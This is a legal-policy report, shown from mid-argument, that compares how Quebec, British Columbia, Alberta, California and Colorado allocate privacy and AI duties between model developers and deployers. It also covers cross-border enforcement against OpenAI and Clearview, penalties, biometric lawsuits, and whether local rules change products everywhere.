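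Developers must also tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. They may withhold trade secrets, but must tell deployers if they withhold information that deployers need for their notices.

The 2026 law keeps much of the old documentation requirement in shorter form but drops the duty of care, the public inventory and the reports to the attorney general. A developer that finds its hiring tool marks down women must describe this to employers as a known risk, but it does not have to fix the problem or alert the state. Outsiders lost the most, because documentation that goes only to deployers does not help a rejected applicant or a researcher who wants to know which tools have problems.

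In other respects the new law is less favourable to developers. Under the old Act, a developer that met the Act's requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, but compliance with the new law is no defence to other claims. The new law also confirms that a developer can be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes for a decision its technology influenced. The court would determine the developer's and the deployer's shares of the fault.

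### General-purpose models and uses the developer did not intend

Colorado's 2026 law has no category for general-purpose models. It mentions large language models only when it excludes spreadsheets that do not use them. A model becomes covered when someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision, so on a broad reading any employer could turn a frontier developer into a developer of covered technology. Several provisions prevent this:

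- A developer owes documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology, or contracted for it, to influence consequential decisions.
- A company that supplies a component does not count as a developer if another business builds it into covered technology without the company's actual knowledge.
- A company stops counting as the developer if an unrelated business modifies the technology in a way that changes its intended use.
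- A developer is not liable for discrimination caused by a use that it did not intend, document, market or contract for.

An employer that pastes applications into an ordinary chatbot, against the developer's terms, is therefore not entitled to documentation and bears the duties alone. If a vendor builds a hiring product on a frontier developer's API, the vendor owes the employer the documentation. The frontier developer shares that duty only if it promoted or contracted its model for such products and knows about this one. It would know if it negotiated the sale with a recruitment company, but might not if the vendor signed up online. The rule gives developers a reason not to ask what their customers are building. A frontier developer that sells its own screening assistant to employers owes them everything on the list.

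The law is hardest to apply when the developer's terms neither allow nor forbid such decisions. A licence for any lawful business purpose arguably includes hiring, but the developer could argue that Colorado's law requires a more specific connection. California's test is easier to apply to that kind of licence because it treats permitting a use as intending it.

### Whether developers can foresee uses

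Businesses that commented on California's draft asked for a test based on intent, and the argument for one is that developers cannot foresee what their customers will do. In hiring, for example, the employer writes the prompt, sets the criteria and supplies the applications, so a developer that assessed "hiring" in general would learn little about whether one employer's ranking was fair. A test based on capability also treats every strong model alike, so it cannot separate risky training from harmless training. A developer responsible for every use would also have a reason to watch its customers' prompts more closely, which would reduce privacy.

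EPIC and its allies wanted California to keep the broader draft. The best argument for their position is that deployers cannot fix problems in a model whose training data and internals they cannot see. An employer can detect a bias by changing names on test applications, but it cannot trace the bias to the training data or remove it from the model. Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced racial and gender bias in models' hiring decisions by editing the models' internal representations of race and gender, which cannot be done through an API.

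The industry's argument is strong against liability for uses that nobody could have anticipated, but weaker against a duty to document. A developer can describe its training data and test results without predicting who will use the model. Hiring and lending are obvious uses, and outside researchers already test models for them. But the advocates' argument does not justify holding a developer responsible for a badly written prompt. Colorado divides fault by share, which would address both problems if its law did not also excuse developers from every use they did not intend.

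### Who owes what

| Jurisdiction | Developer, for its own training | Developer, to business customers | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Consent or an exception; necessary information only; destruction or anonymisation after use | As a contractor: confidentiality, reports of breaches, checks by the customer | Privacy impact assessment; written contract; notice, reasons and a chance to be heard for automated decisions |
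| British Columbia and Alberta | Consent or an exception; reasonable purpose | Whatever the contract requires | Responsible for information it passes to contractors; general rules on purpose and accuracy |
| California | Notice; risk assessment for sensitive information and some training | Facts for the customer's risk assessment; limits on use of the customer's data | Risk assessment; notice; opt-out or an exception; explanation on request |
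| Colorado | Privacy Act duties for data that is not public | Documentation and updates, if it markets or licenses the model for consequential decisions | Notice; explanation of adverse outcomes; correction; human review |

The developer has most of the duties in the first column, but in California and Colorado these rarely apply to public web pages. The duties in the last column apply to frontier developers only when they themselves use a model to make decisions.

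### Pressure through contracts

Deployers can shift some of their burden to developers by contract. Suppose a Quebec retailer wants to screen job applicants with a model hosted in the United States. Under the province's Private Sector Act, it must assess the effects on privacy before acquiring the system and before sending personal information outside Quebec. It may send the information only if it concludes that the information will be adequately protected. The Act also requires a written contract that obliges the provider to report confidentiality breaches and let the retailer's privacy officer check compliance.

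California similarly requires a business's contract with a service provider to limit how the provider uses personal information and to let the business take reasonable steps to check compliance, which may include yearly audits. A business that never uses these rights may find it harder to claim that it had no reason to suspect a violation. A business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must also describe the technology's logic, assumptions and limitations in its risk assessment. In Colorado, anyone who reviews an adverse decision needs enough information to understand the output's limitations and the principal factors behind it.

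A careful deployer would ask the developer for documentation, limits on data use, audit rights and notice before the model changes. A small employer that signs up online cannot negotiate any of these, so it has to rely on what the developer offers every customer.

Limits on data use are the easiest contract terms for deployers to get from developers. Every customer in Quebec and California needs much the same clause, so a developer can put it in its standard terms. King and colleagues found that large developers typically exclude business customers' data from training. The law is probably not the only reason, since these customers would want to protect their secrets anyway, but without such a clause many of them would find it hard to use a developer's services lawfully.

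Audit rights are less useful in practice. A developer with many API customers cannot let each of them inspect its systems, and is more likely to offer an outside auditor's security report, which would not cover whether the model ranks applicants fairly. OpenAI refused to let four Canadian regulators examine its systems, so an employer on standard terms is unlikely to get more access.

Developers can supply documentation with less work if they write one version for all deployers. Colorado lets them announce material updates in public release notes if they directly notify each deployer that the notes are available. An employer may learn from general documentation that a model can be biased, but not how the bias affects applicants for warehouse jobs in Denver.

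A developer can also respond to these requests by forbidding the use. The employer must then choose between breaching the terms and buying a hiring product from a vendor. The vendor has more bargaining power with the frontier developer than the employer does, because it buys more and its business depends on answering employers' questions. Most of the negotiation probably takes place between the vendor and the developer, and the employer benefits only to the extent that the vendor passes on what it obtains.

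Colorado's law weakens this pressure in one respect, because a deployer need not pass on details that the developer never supplied. A deployer that receives little therefore has less to disclose and less reason to insist on more. Deployers also cannot sue under the law to get the documentation, because only the attorney general can enforce the developer's duty to provide it.

The same law strengthens deployers' position by voiding any contract clause that makes one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks this change requires an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors. If a developer's standard terms make the customer pay for every claim arising from its use of the service, that clause will be void where the developer's own conduct caused the discrimination. But the ban does not protect an employer that used the model in a way the developer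 did not intend, if the developer met its documentation duties. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants when the chatbot's terms forbid this could therefore have to pay the developer's share of the liability as well as its own.

Contracts also do little to control how developers collect training data. The retailer can use its contract to protect the applicants' files it supplies, but it usually has no legal duty concerning text the developer scraped, so it has little reason to ask how that text was collected.

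### When the developer is also the deployer

A frontier developer has no customer to share the duties with when it uses its own model to make decisions about people.

When a developer runs its own chatbot, the privacy duties for users' conversations fall on it directly. The rules on automated decisions usually do not, because a chatbot that gives advice leaves the decision to the user. Section 12.1 of Quebec's law covers decisions of any kind, so it can still apply to decisions about the user's account. If software alone closes an account, or concludes that a user is probably under 18 and restricts what they can do, the developer owes the user notice, reasons and a hearing. California and Colorado would not require this, because access to a chatbot is not on either state's list of covered decisions.

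A developer that screens job applicants with its own model has the same duties as any other employer. Colorado does not treat a company as the developer of a system that it uses only internally, but the company is still a deployer. It also cannot excuse a thin explanation by blaming a supplier for missing documentation. These duties cover few people compared with the number who use the developer's products, but they would still be a useful test. If a developer cannot give accurate reasons for its own model's rankings, its customers are unlikely to be able to either.

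A developer will find it harder to rely on Colorado's protections for unintended uses when it sells an agent that acts for consumers. If it advertises the agent for finding a flat or applying for a loan, it has marketed the agent for that purpose. It would then have to argue that the agent makes no consequential decision about the user, a question that is unsettled. A landlord who receives an application from the agent also has no contract with the developer through which to ask for documentation.

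Under California's rules, account log-ins combined with passwords are sensitive personal information, so a developer whose AI agent uses them to enter people's accounts would normally need a risk assessment. If the company running the AI agent also acts as a person's authorised agent for privacy requests, it may use that person's information only to fulfil the requests, verify identity or prevent fraud, so it could not train a model on it.

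## Enforcement against developers based elsewhere

The six American developers whose privacy policies King and colleagues studied are all headquartered in California or Washington State. Any other state or province that wants to enforce its privacy law against them must do so across a border. Its law must apply to companies that may have no office there, and its penalties must be large enough to matter to them.

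### OpenAI's objections to Canadian jurisdiction

OpenAI OpCo, which runs ChatGPT, is registered in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco. In the joint investigation, it challenged the regulators' jurisdiction on several grounds.

OpenAI had no office or employees in Canada before it released ChatGPT there on 30 November 2022, and its most important argument was that Canadian law could not govern anything it did before that date. By then it had done much of the scraping for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the regulators would have lost a large part of their case if the argument had succeeded.

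Canadian privacy law can apply to a foreign company with a "real and substantial connection" to the country. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners found that OpenAI had one, without relying on any physical presence. By January 2024 ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada, including several hundred thousand paying subscribers. OpenAI's terms of service covered them, and their information passed between Canada and the United States. The regulators cited a 2017 ruling about the website Globe24h, in which the Federal Court treated online activity as happening "both here and there".

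For the period before ChatGPT's release, the regulators relied on OpenAI's admission that it had developed ChatGPT partly with information about people in Canada or from Canadian websites. They considered this development inseparable from the commercial service that followed, and noted that OpenAI had kept the datasets and still trained on them. The argument that development is inseparable from the service works only for a developer that later offers its product in Canada.

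Quebec's regulator, the CAI, also held more broadly that an invasion of privacy happens where the affected person lives, so the person's residence in Quebec is enough to connect the case to the province.

The regulators also rejected OpenAI's argument that the statutes exempt what users generate for personal purposes. The exemption covers only exclusively personal purposes, and OpenAI sells subscriptions and API access. In response to the claim that British Columbia's law gives way to the federal one, the provincial commissioner noted that this reading would exclude the province from every case the federal office also took up, and that earlier joint investigations of Facebook and TikTok had already addressed the argument.

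Scassa found it disappointing that large American companies so regularly question whether Canadian privacy law applies to them. The objections rarely succeed, but each one gives a company another issue to take to court.

### The Clearview AI ruling in British Columbia

Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that sells mainly to police, left the Canadian market in July 2020, while the same four regulators were investigating it. In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner ordered it to stay out of the province and make "best efforts" to stop collecting images of people there without consent and to delete those it had.

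The Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously upheld the commissioner's order in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* on 18 February 2026. Clearview had marketed its service to organisations in the province until July 2020, and it accepted that this was a sufficient connection to the province. The court held that leaving the province did not end the commissioner's power to make orders about that conduct, including orders for the future. It quoted an Alberta judge's remark that the rule of law would mean little if a company could "escape the consequences of that investigation by leaving the jurisdiction".

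After July 2020 Clearview had no clients in British Columbia, and its only remaining contact with the province was through its crawler. The court rejected Clearview's argument that this contact was incidental because the crawler ignored location. It concluded that access to the province was essential to Clearview, because the business depended on gathering images of faces from everywhere and the company said it could not leave British Columbia out. The court also gave weight to the importance of privacy, and observed that Clearview's position would make any company that gathers personal information worldwide immune from local privacy laws.

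Clearview objected that a single photograph of one British Columbian would then be enough to bring a company under the province's law. The court answered that this case involved systematic collection on a very large scale, some 30 billion images by 2023, but it did not say how much collection is needed for the law to apply. It also rejected the complaint that companies would face several regulators at once, because more than one government can have a legitimate interest in the same cross-border conduct.

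The reasoning fits a crawler that gathers text for a language model, which also collects text regardless of where the author lives. A developer could try to distinguish the case by arguing that Clearview sold information about people, whereas names and personal details are a by-product of collecting text. That argument seems more relevant to whether the purpose was reasonable than to jurisdiction. In any case, developers that run a chatbot in Canada have customers there, as Clearview did before July 2020. The ruling matters most for a company that scrapes Canadian websites but offers no service in Canada, such as one that only publishes models for download.

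Blakes' *Connections Matter* (2026) compares the ruling with *Airbnb v. Ware*, in which the same court held that a foreign company's relationship to other defendants, or its ancillary activities, cannot alone establish the connection. A developer whose only link to the province is a local employer's use of a product built on its model might rely on that case to dispute the connection.

The court's ruling on the remedy may prove as useful to regulators as its ruling on jurisdiction. Clearview argued that an order to use "best efforts" was too vague to enforce. The judges disagreed, saying that such orders are routine in privacy cases and leave room to fit the remedy to the company. A regulator that wanted a developer to remove people from its training data could use the same wording without first proving that complete removal was possible.

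Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal on 20 April and filed its last arguments on 1 June, according to the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), which listed no decision as of 4 June. Clearview is also fighting the orders in Alberta, where it won a partial victory on the meaning of "publication", and in Quebec. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*, the Quebec court had ruled on a request to seal parts of the file but not on the order itself.

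### Size thresholds in California and Colorado

American privacy statutes also exempt businesses below a certain size. The CCPA applies to a for-profit company that does business in California and meets any one of these conditions:

- its gross annual revenue exceeds US$26.625 million, a figure the state adjusts for inflation;
- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year;
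- it earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Every frontier developer with a commercial product meets the first condition, however it handles data.

The Colorado Privacy Act covers companies of any revenue that do business in the state or aim products at its residents, if they process the personal data of at least 100,000 residents a year. The threshold falls to 25,000 if the company also makes money, or gets a discount, from selling personal data. Colorado excludes much public information from its definition of personal data, so people whose posts are scraped add less to the count than users do. A chatbot with 100,000 Colorado users a year, fewer than 2% of the state's roughly six million people, meets the higher threshold. A developer that publishes downloadable models and runs no service of its own might never reach it.

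Like Canadian courts, U.S. courts have moved toward allowing lawsuits against companies based elsewhere. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a California shopper sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California over data it allegedly took from his phone during a purchase.

### Powers and penalties

The regulators differ more in what they can do to a company than in whether they can reach it.

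| Law and enforcer | Orders | Maximum penalty | Claims by individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA (OPC) | None; can ask the Federal Court for one | No fine for breaching the consent or accuracy rules | Damages in the Federal Court after an OPC report |
| Quebec's Private Sector Act (CAI) | Yes | Administrative: C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Penal: C$25 million or 4%. The greater amount applies, and penal fines double for repeat offences | Punitive damages of at least C$1,000 for intentional or grossly negligent violations |
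| PIPA-BC and PIPA-AB (each province's commissioner) | Yes | C$100,000 for offences, which include disobeying an order | Damages, once an order against the company is final |
| CCPA (CalPrivacy and the state attorney general) | Yes, or through the courts | US$2,663 per violation; US$7,988 if intentional or involving children under 16 | Certain data breaches only |
| Colorado Privacy Act (attorney general and district attorneys) | Through the courts | US$20,000 per violation in most cases | None |

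Quebec's percentages exceed its fixed amounts once a company's turnover passes C$500 million for administrative penalties and C$625 million for penal fines, so for a frontier developer only the percentages matter. If T is worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, the limits are

administrative penalty = 0.02 × T

penal fine = 0.04 × T

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about US$13 billion. At that revenue, the CAI could impose a penalty of up to US$260 million, and a court could fine the company up to US$520 million after a prosecution. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had more than US$400 billion in revenue in 2025, the limits would exceed US$8 billion and US$16 billion.

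The CAI would have difficulty imposing fines near these maximums in the OpenAI case. The penalties came into force on 22 September 2023, after OpenAI had collected most of the text for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The regulator would have a stronger case against conduct that continued after that date, such as keeping the old datasets or training on users' chats by default. It would also have to decide which company's turnover to use, since the company it investigated is a subsidiary of a larger group.

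Even the largest administrative penalty might not deter a company with OpenAI's access to capital. It would be about 0.24% of the US$110 billion in new investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026.

A Quebec regulator would also have trouble collecting a penalty through a California court, because the state's statute on recognising foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties. Its leverage would come from the developer's wish to keep its subscribers and business customers in Canada. Clearview had much less to lose because it had already left the country.

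British Columbia and Alberta can make orders, but their maximum financial penalty of C$100,000 would be trivial to a frontier developer. An organisation that ignores an order may also face court proceedings and the resulting publicity.

The American limits apply per violation, so total fines can be large. If CalPrivacy counted one violation for each of 100,000 Californians, the maximum would be about US$266 million, or about US$799 million if the violations were intentional. Its actual fines have been far lower, including US$632,500 for the carmaker Honda and US$1.35 million for the retailer Tractor Supply, both in 2025. Those cases concerned opt-outs, privacy notices and contracts with other companies, not model training.

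### What has followed the OpenAI findings

The four offices do not appear to have fined OpenAI, sued it or issued an order against it since they published their findings in May 2026. They are monitoring its commitments instead, and British Columbia and Alberta are taking part even though they found the complaint unresolved.

That restraint also affects individuals, who in both provinces can claim damages under the privacy statute only after the commissioner has made an order or a company has been convicted of an offence, and no appeal remains. Unless OpenAI is subject to such an order or conviction, a British Columbian whose details ChatGPT disclosed cannot claim these damages, despite the finding that OpenAI lacked consent.

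The OPC cannot make orders, but it can ask the Federal Court to hear a case afresh and issue one. It normally has a year from its report to apply, so its deadline in the OpenAI case is May 2027. The office uses this power when a company refuses to cooperate. Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case* reports that the commissioner asked the court to order Google to remove particular search results after Google rejected his recommendations. The OPC had published its findings in August 2025 and went to court about a year later. OpenAI avoided court by agreeing to enough of what the office wanted.

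### State lawsuits over chatbots

American states have been readier to sue, but their privacy claims have been part of broader cases about harm to children and misleading advertising.

Utah sued Snap, Snapchat's owner, in June 2025. Much of the complaint concerns the app's effect on young people, but part concerns My AI, its built-in chatbot. The state alleged that Snap had misled users about what happened to their information. It also alleged violations of the Utah Consumer Privacy Act, including that Snap had not properly told users how it handled sensitive data or let them opt out. Snap is a deployer, because My AI runs on models from other companies, including OpenAI. Utah did not need to sue those developers, because Snap had made the promises to users.

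In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The state brought consumer-protection claims about the dangers to children and a claim under its new data protection law, which had taken effect on 1 January. That timing gives the company two possible defences. Most of the conduct in the complaint probably happened before the law applied, and the law requires the attorney general to give a company 30 days to correct a violation before suing.

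Both cases concern whether a company was honest with its users and protected minors, not whether a developer may train on personal information. Those claims are easier to prove because a court can compare a company's public statements with what its product does and does not need to examine a training dataset.

Several states also sued OpenAI, the largest developer, in October 2026, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). *La Floride demande une injonction pour empêcher OpenAI de poursuivre le développement* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a judge to stop the company from creating new models without independent oversight and to keep minors off ChatGPT, in a case that accuses it of harming children. The first request goes much further than anything the Canadian privacy regulators recommended.

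British Columbia has also turned to an American court, where its government is among those suing OpenAI over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in the province. Owen (2026), in *Tumbler Ridge*, reports that a California judge has ordered the release of the attacker's exchanges with ChatGPT. A judgment from the developer's home state avoids the problem of collecting a foreign penalty. The order also shows the value of a court's power to compel evidence, because OpenAI had refused to let the four privacy regulators examine its systems.

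### Biometric lawsuits in Illinois

Illinois lets people sue companies that violate their rights under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The Act requires a company to get a person's written release before it collects certain identifiers, including a scan of their face geometry or a voiceprint. People can claim US$1,000 for a negligent violation or US$5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook paid US$650 million to settle a class action over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs.

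Under pressure from litigation in Illinois, Clearview agreed to take steps to stop acquiring facial data from the state's residents and to block searches of the data it already had on them. When British Columbia's commissioner later asked about similar measures for his province, Clearview answered that it could not take them and did not explain why. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia treated the lack of explanation as a reason to uphold the "best efforts" order.

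In 2025 a federal judge approved a class settlement that gave the plaintiffs a 23% stake in Clearview because the company could not afford a large cash payment. The stake was then valued at about US$52 million, and the people whose faces Clearview had scraped would gain if its value rose.

The Illinois statute poses much less risk to a company that trains on text. It expressly excludes writing samples and photographs, although measurements taken from a photographed face may still count. Voice features are more likely to lead to claims. When someone talks to a chatbot, the model converts the sound into numbers, but a plaintiff would have to show that those numbers are a voiceprint. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over numerical "face signatures" because the signatures could not identify the person. A developer could make the same argument about a system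 that recognizes words but cannot identify the speaker. A 2024 amendment also greatly reduced potential damages by treating repeated collection of the same identifier by the same method as a single violation.

Canadian courts have been less receptive to claims of this kind. In one British Columbia case, the plaintiff alleged that shopping mall directories had secretly collected visitors' biometric data. The trial court refused to let the case proceed as a class action, partly because the plaintiff had not defined an identifiable group of people (Bennett Jones, *Courts Continue Close Scrutiny of Privacy Class Actions*, 2026). The province's Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in August (Mach, *BCCA*, 2026). Anyone suing over scraped text would have the same difficulty defining a group, since a training dataset has no list of the people in it.

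### Negotiation compared with litigation

Canadian regulators have used little of their power against frontier developers. Quebec can impose penalties in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but it responded to OpenAI's violations with recommendations. The best argument for this approach is that negotiation works faster.

The litigation record supports that defence. British Columbia ordered Clearview to act in December 2021, and more than four years later the company was still seeking an appeal and had kept collecting data. The federal case against Facebook has taken even longer. The OPC published its findings in 2019, went to court in 2020, lost in 2023 and won on appeal in 2024. The Supreme Court of Canada heard the case in March 2026, and its docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* showed no judgment by early July.

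By comparison, OpenAI described its new safeguards in September 2025, eight months before the final report, and the regulators then obtained further commitments with deadlines of three and six months. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026), federal commissioner Dufresne said the offices had "identified emerging privacy issues early". That description is generous, because the report came three and a half years after ChatGPT's release and covered two models that OpenAI had already retired. Still, if the regulators had issued an order in 2023 and OpenAI had contested it, the case could easily have still been in court in 2026, with no masking filter in place.

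Speed is a weaker defence of the terms the regulators accepted. OpenAI agreed mostly to explain its practices better and to keep safeguards it had already built. It did not agree to stop collecting data from social media and forums or to turn off training on chats by default, the measures most likely to reduce its supply of useful data. A company has less reason to make major concessions if it believes the regulator will not make an order.

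The two approaches can also be combined, and Quebec's dispute over default settings is well suited to an order. The CAI would only have to tell OpenAI to change one setting for users in Quebec, without working out how to remove anyone from a trained model or obtain consent from strangers. OpenAI would probably appeal, but the dispute is over the meaning of one section of the Act, and a ruling would settle it for every developer with a chatbot in the province. The CAI has said it will consider how OpenAI carries out the recommendations before deciding whether to issue orders, and the last of OpenAI's dated commitments was due on 6 November 2026.

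## Whether a local rule changes the product for everyone

If Quebec's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop training on chats by default, the company could change the setting for accounts in Quebec and leave it as it is elsewhere. It can't respond as easily to the privacy offices of British Columbia and Alberta, which found that it lacked consent for the scraped text used to train its models. The same model serves users in Vancouver, Denver and Paris, so a change to its pre-training data affects all of them.

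### What a developer can vary by place

A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and uses the same weights to serve everybody. It can vary much of the product around those weights, because it can tell roughly where users are by their accounts, payment details or internet addresses. It can show a notice only to Canadians, switch off a feature in one state, or give Californians extra rights.

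A developer can follow some rules about training in one place only. Chats usually come from an account, so it could leave out Quebec's chats when it fine-tunes a model. Scraped text is harder to separate by province, because a forum post rarely shows where its author lives, let alone where the other people it mentions live. Clearview AI similarly said that it could not leave British Columbia out. To follow British Columbia's consent rule, a developer would in practice have to apply it to scraped text about people everywhere.

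Filters on a model's answers are a harder case. A developer could block answers about a Quebec woman only for users in Quebec, but that would do her little good if her employer's head office in Toronto could still get them.

A company facing a strict local rule can respond in four ways, each with its own cost:

- follow the rule everywhere: L + W
- follow it only where it applies: L + D
- leave the place: V
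- ignore or contest the rule: P

A company facing a local privacy rule can comply only for local people, comply for everyone, leave the area, or break the rule. Complying only for local people means paying for their compliance and for running a separate version. Complying for everyone avoids the separate version but adds the cost of compliance for people elsewhere. Leaving gives up the local profit, and breaking the rule brings expected penalties and legal costs. A company that cared only about money would choose the cheapest option.

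For a notice, D is small, so the company can easily comply in one place. For a consent rule on scraped text, D includes training a second frontier model, which makes local compliance unrealistic. W is also very high, because the developer would lose much of the training data for its main product. P is low in British Columbia and Alberta, where fines are small and neither privacy commissioner has issued an order against OpenAI. This may explain why OpenAI kept training on scraped text and tried to reduce the regulators' concerns in other ways. Leaving the two provinces might not have ended its legal exposure there, as Clearview found.

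### The Brussels effect and the California effect

One government's strict rule can change what companies do elsewhere. Legal scholars call this the "Brussels effect" when the rule comes from the European Union and the "California effect" when it comes from a state like California. Anu Bradford, the law professor who set out the Brussels effect in a 2012 article, argues that a company adopts one global standard when it cannot divide its product between markets, or when using a single standard saves more than following looser rules elsewhere would. In the usual example, many scholars assume that carmakers built to California's emissions limits for the whole country because two designs would have cost more.

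In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Frankenreiter used the EU's GDPR to test whether a local privacy law leads companies to change their products for everyone. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and did not require American companies to give Americans the same protection as Europeans. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019.

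Many American websites added text to their privacy policies when the GDPR took effect, but much of it helped only Europeans. Half of the 357 websites in the American sample added at least 10% new text between April and July 2018, compared with about 6% of them in an ordinary three-month period. For 150 of these websites, coders checked by hand whether the policy met nine of the GDPR's requirements. By October 2018 the average policy met 2.98 of them for European users and 1.23 for Americans. Only ten websites met more than half of the requirements for Americans.

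The cost of maintaining separate versions does not seem to be the main reason some companies extended protection to everyone. Frankenreiter suggests that some wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy. The study is limited because a privacy policy shows what a company promises, not what it does. Companies may also find it easier to distinguish Germans from Americans than Californians from Nevadans. Still, Frankenreiter concluded that the results cast doubt on the common expectation that the CCPA would protect people nationwide.

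These findings apply most directly to notices and individual rights, which a company can easily offer in one place and not another. They suggest that AI developers will often limit such changes to the places that require them. Training is closer to Bradford's case of a product that a company cannot divide. Her theory implies that a strict rule on scraped text would change the model for everyone, but only if the developer chose to follow it. The high cost of following the rule everywhere gives the developer more reason to resist it.

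The spread of local rules is not always welcome. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter warned that the mechanism that might lead Google to offer Americans better privacy could also lead companies to censor speech because of another country's repressive law. A government's requirement that developers keep certain subjects out of training data could spread in the same way.

### A filter for everyone and a blog post for Canadians

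OpenAI's masking filter now protects people outside Canada. According to a May 2026 report by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners, OpenAI confirmed that it used the filter throughout the development of the models then powering ChatGPT. It did not build those models on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which it had trained without the filter. A private person in Texas therefore benefits as much as one in Ontario, even where the CCPA or a similar statute would not treat the scraped post as personal information. If a developer publishes a model's weights, every copy keeps this kind of protection.

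OpenAI promised the regulators a blog post for Canadians and agreed to promote it in the Canadian media. It did not mention a country in its other promises. OpenAI could limit the new training notice for people without accounts to Canada or show it everywhere. The fuller help article is a web page that anyone can read. Under a planned safeguard, the models would refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives. This would probably apply everywhere because it changes how the models respond.

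Quebec's rule on default settings has not had a similar effect, and OpenAI does not appear to have changed the default even for users there. OpenAI would lose little by complying, since it would give up the chats of only one province. It may be resisting more because accepting the rule in Quebec would make it harder to tell other governments that the rule is unworkable.

### Photo tools withheld in Illinois and Texas

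Google has dealt with some state laws by withholding features. In autumn 2025 it confirmed that users in Illinois and Texas could not ask Google Photos to edit their pictures, according to Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois*. The editing tool and Ask Photos, which lets people search their photo library by typing questions, both use Google's Gemini models. Google said it was working to bring Ask Photos to more users but did not explain why it had left out these two states.

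The most likely reason is their biometric privacy laws. Both tools depend on a feature called Face Groups, which uses facial recognition to group pictures of the same person. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* tells users that they must confirm which group shows their own face. 9to5Google pointed out that the other people in their photos have usually not given any consent. Google had also agreed in 2025 to pay Texas US$1.375 billion to settle claims, some of them about collecting voiceprints and face geometry.

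Two law professors offered more specific explanations. Frank Fagan of the South Texas College of Law speculated that Google might be training Gemini on the images that people edit, according to PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal in Two States* (2025). Peter Salib of the University of Houston thought the feature might keep data for longer than state law allows, according to DIYPhotography's *Google Pixel 10 Ask Photos Feature Blocked in Texas and Illinois*. Neither had inside knowledge. PetaPixel's headline goes too far in calling the tool illegal, since Google may only have decided that the legal risk was too great.

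The choice of states supports the biometric explanation. In the same two states, Google disabled a tool in 2018 that matched selfies to faces in paintings, according to Proskauer's *Google App Disables Art Selfie Biometric Comparison Tool in Illinois and Texas* (2018). Washington also has a separate biometric law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math*, but it excludes data generated from photographs, and Google's statement did not mention that state. More than 20 states give biometric data extra protection in their general privacy laws, and those laws did not lead Google to withhold the tool either. The risk of an expensive lawsuit seems to have mattered more than whether a state had a rule.

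Google did not have to change Gemini to withhold text-based editing in Google Photos from Illinois users. It can block the feature based on the location of the user's device, and its Gemini app offered the same kind of editing. Illinois users lost the feature instead of getting a more private version, and the people whose faces appear in an Ohio user's photos gained nothing from the Illinois law.

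Other companies may accept the risk. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reports that an Illinois resident sued over the Grok chatbot in October 2026, alleging that it collected and kept faceprints without written consent. If such claims succeed, more developers may copy Google.

### Rights for residents or for everyone

Three of the companies that now develop leading AI models responded differently to the GDPR in 2018. Google and Facebook (now Meta) gave users everywhere essentially the same new privacy policy. Amazon changed the policy on its European websites but not the American one. Facebook's subsidiary WhatsApp, unlike its parent, also kept its old American policy. Pinterest published one policy for everyone but limited some of the rights in it to Europeans.

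Companies have made similar choices about state law. In November 2019, before the CCPA took effect, Microsoft announced that it would honour the law's core rights throughout the United States. OpenAI lets users in any state opt out of training on their chats through an account setting. Its handling of requests about training data also depends mainly on whether it can link the information to the person asking, wherever they live.

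A right that a company extends voluntarily is weaker than one in a statute. Someone in a state without a privacy law has no privacy regulator to turn to if the company refuses a request, and the company can withdraw the right. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let any user ask it to erase their personal information. By January 2019 the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

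### What caused OpenAI's changes

At the news conference on 6 May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner credited the regulators, saying that "following our investigation, OpenAI took steps to improve privacy protections" (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*). An overview published the same day by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners is less direct. It records that OpenAI, in reply to their preliminary report, told them it had already adopted the main measures during the investigation.

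At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the service there about a month later, after adding privacy notices and controls. In April it also gave users a setting that turned off their chat history and training on new chats. The joint Canadian inquiry began only in May, a month after the federal office's own, so the Italian order is the more plausible cause of the new setting.

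The table sorts the changes by how much provincial or state law contributed. "Caused" means the change would probably not have happened without the law, and "hastened" means it would probably have come later. "Recorded" means the company acted for other reasons and the regulators noted the change.

| Change | Where it applies | Role of the law | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian blog post | Canada | Caused | OpenAI promised it to the regulators and published it with their report |
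| Earlier notice for people without accounts | Promise names no country | Caused | The CAI found that the old notice came too late; OpenAI told it in March 2026 that it would change this |
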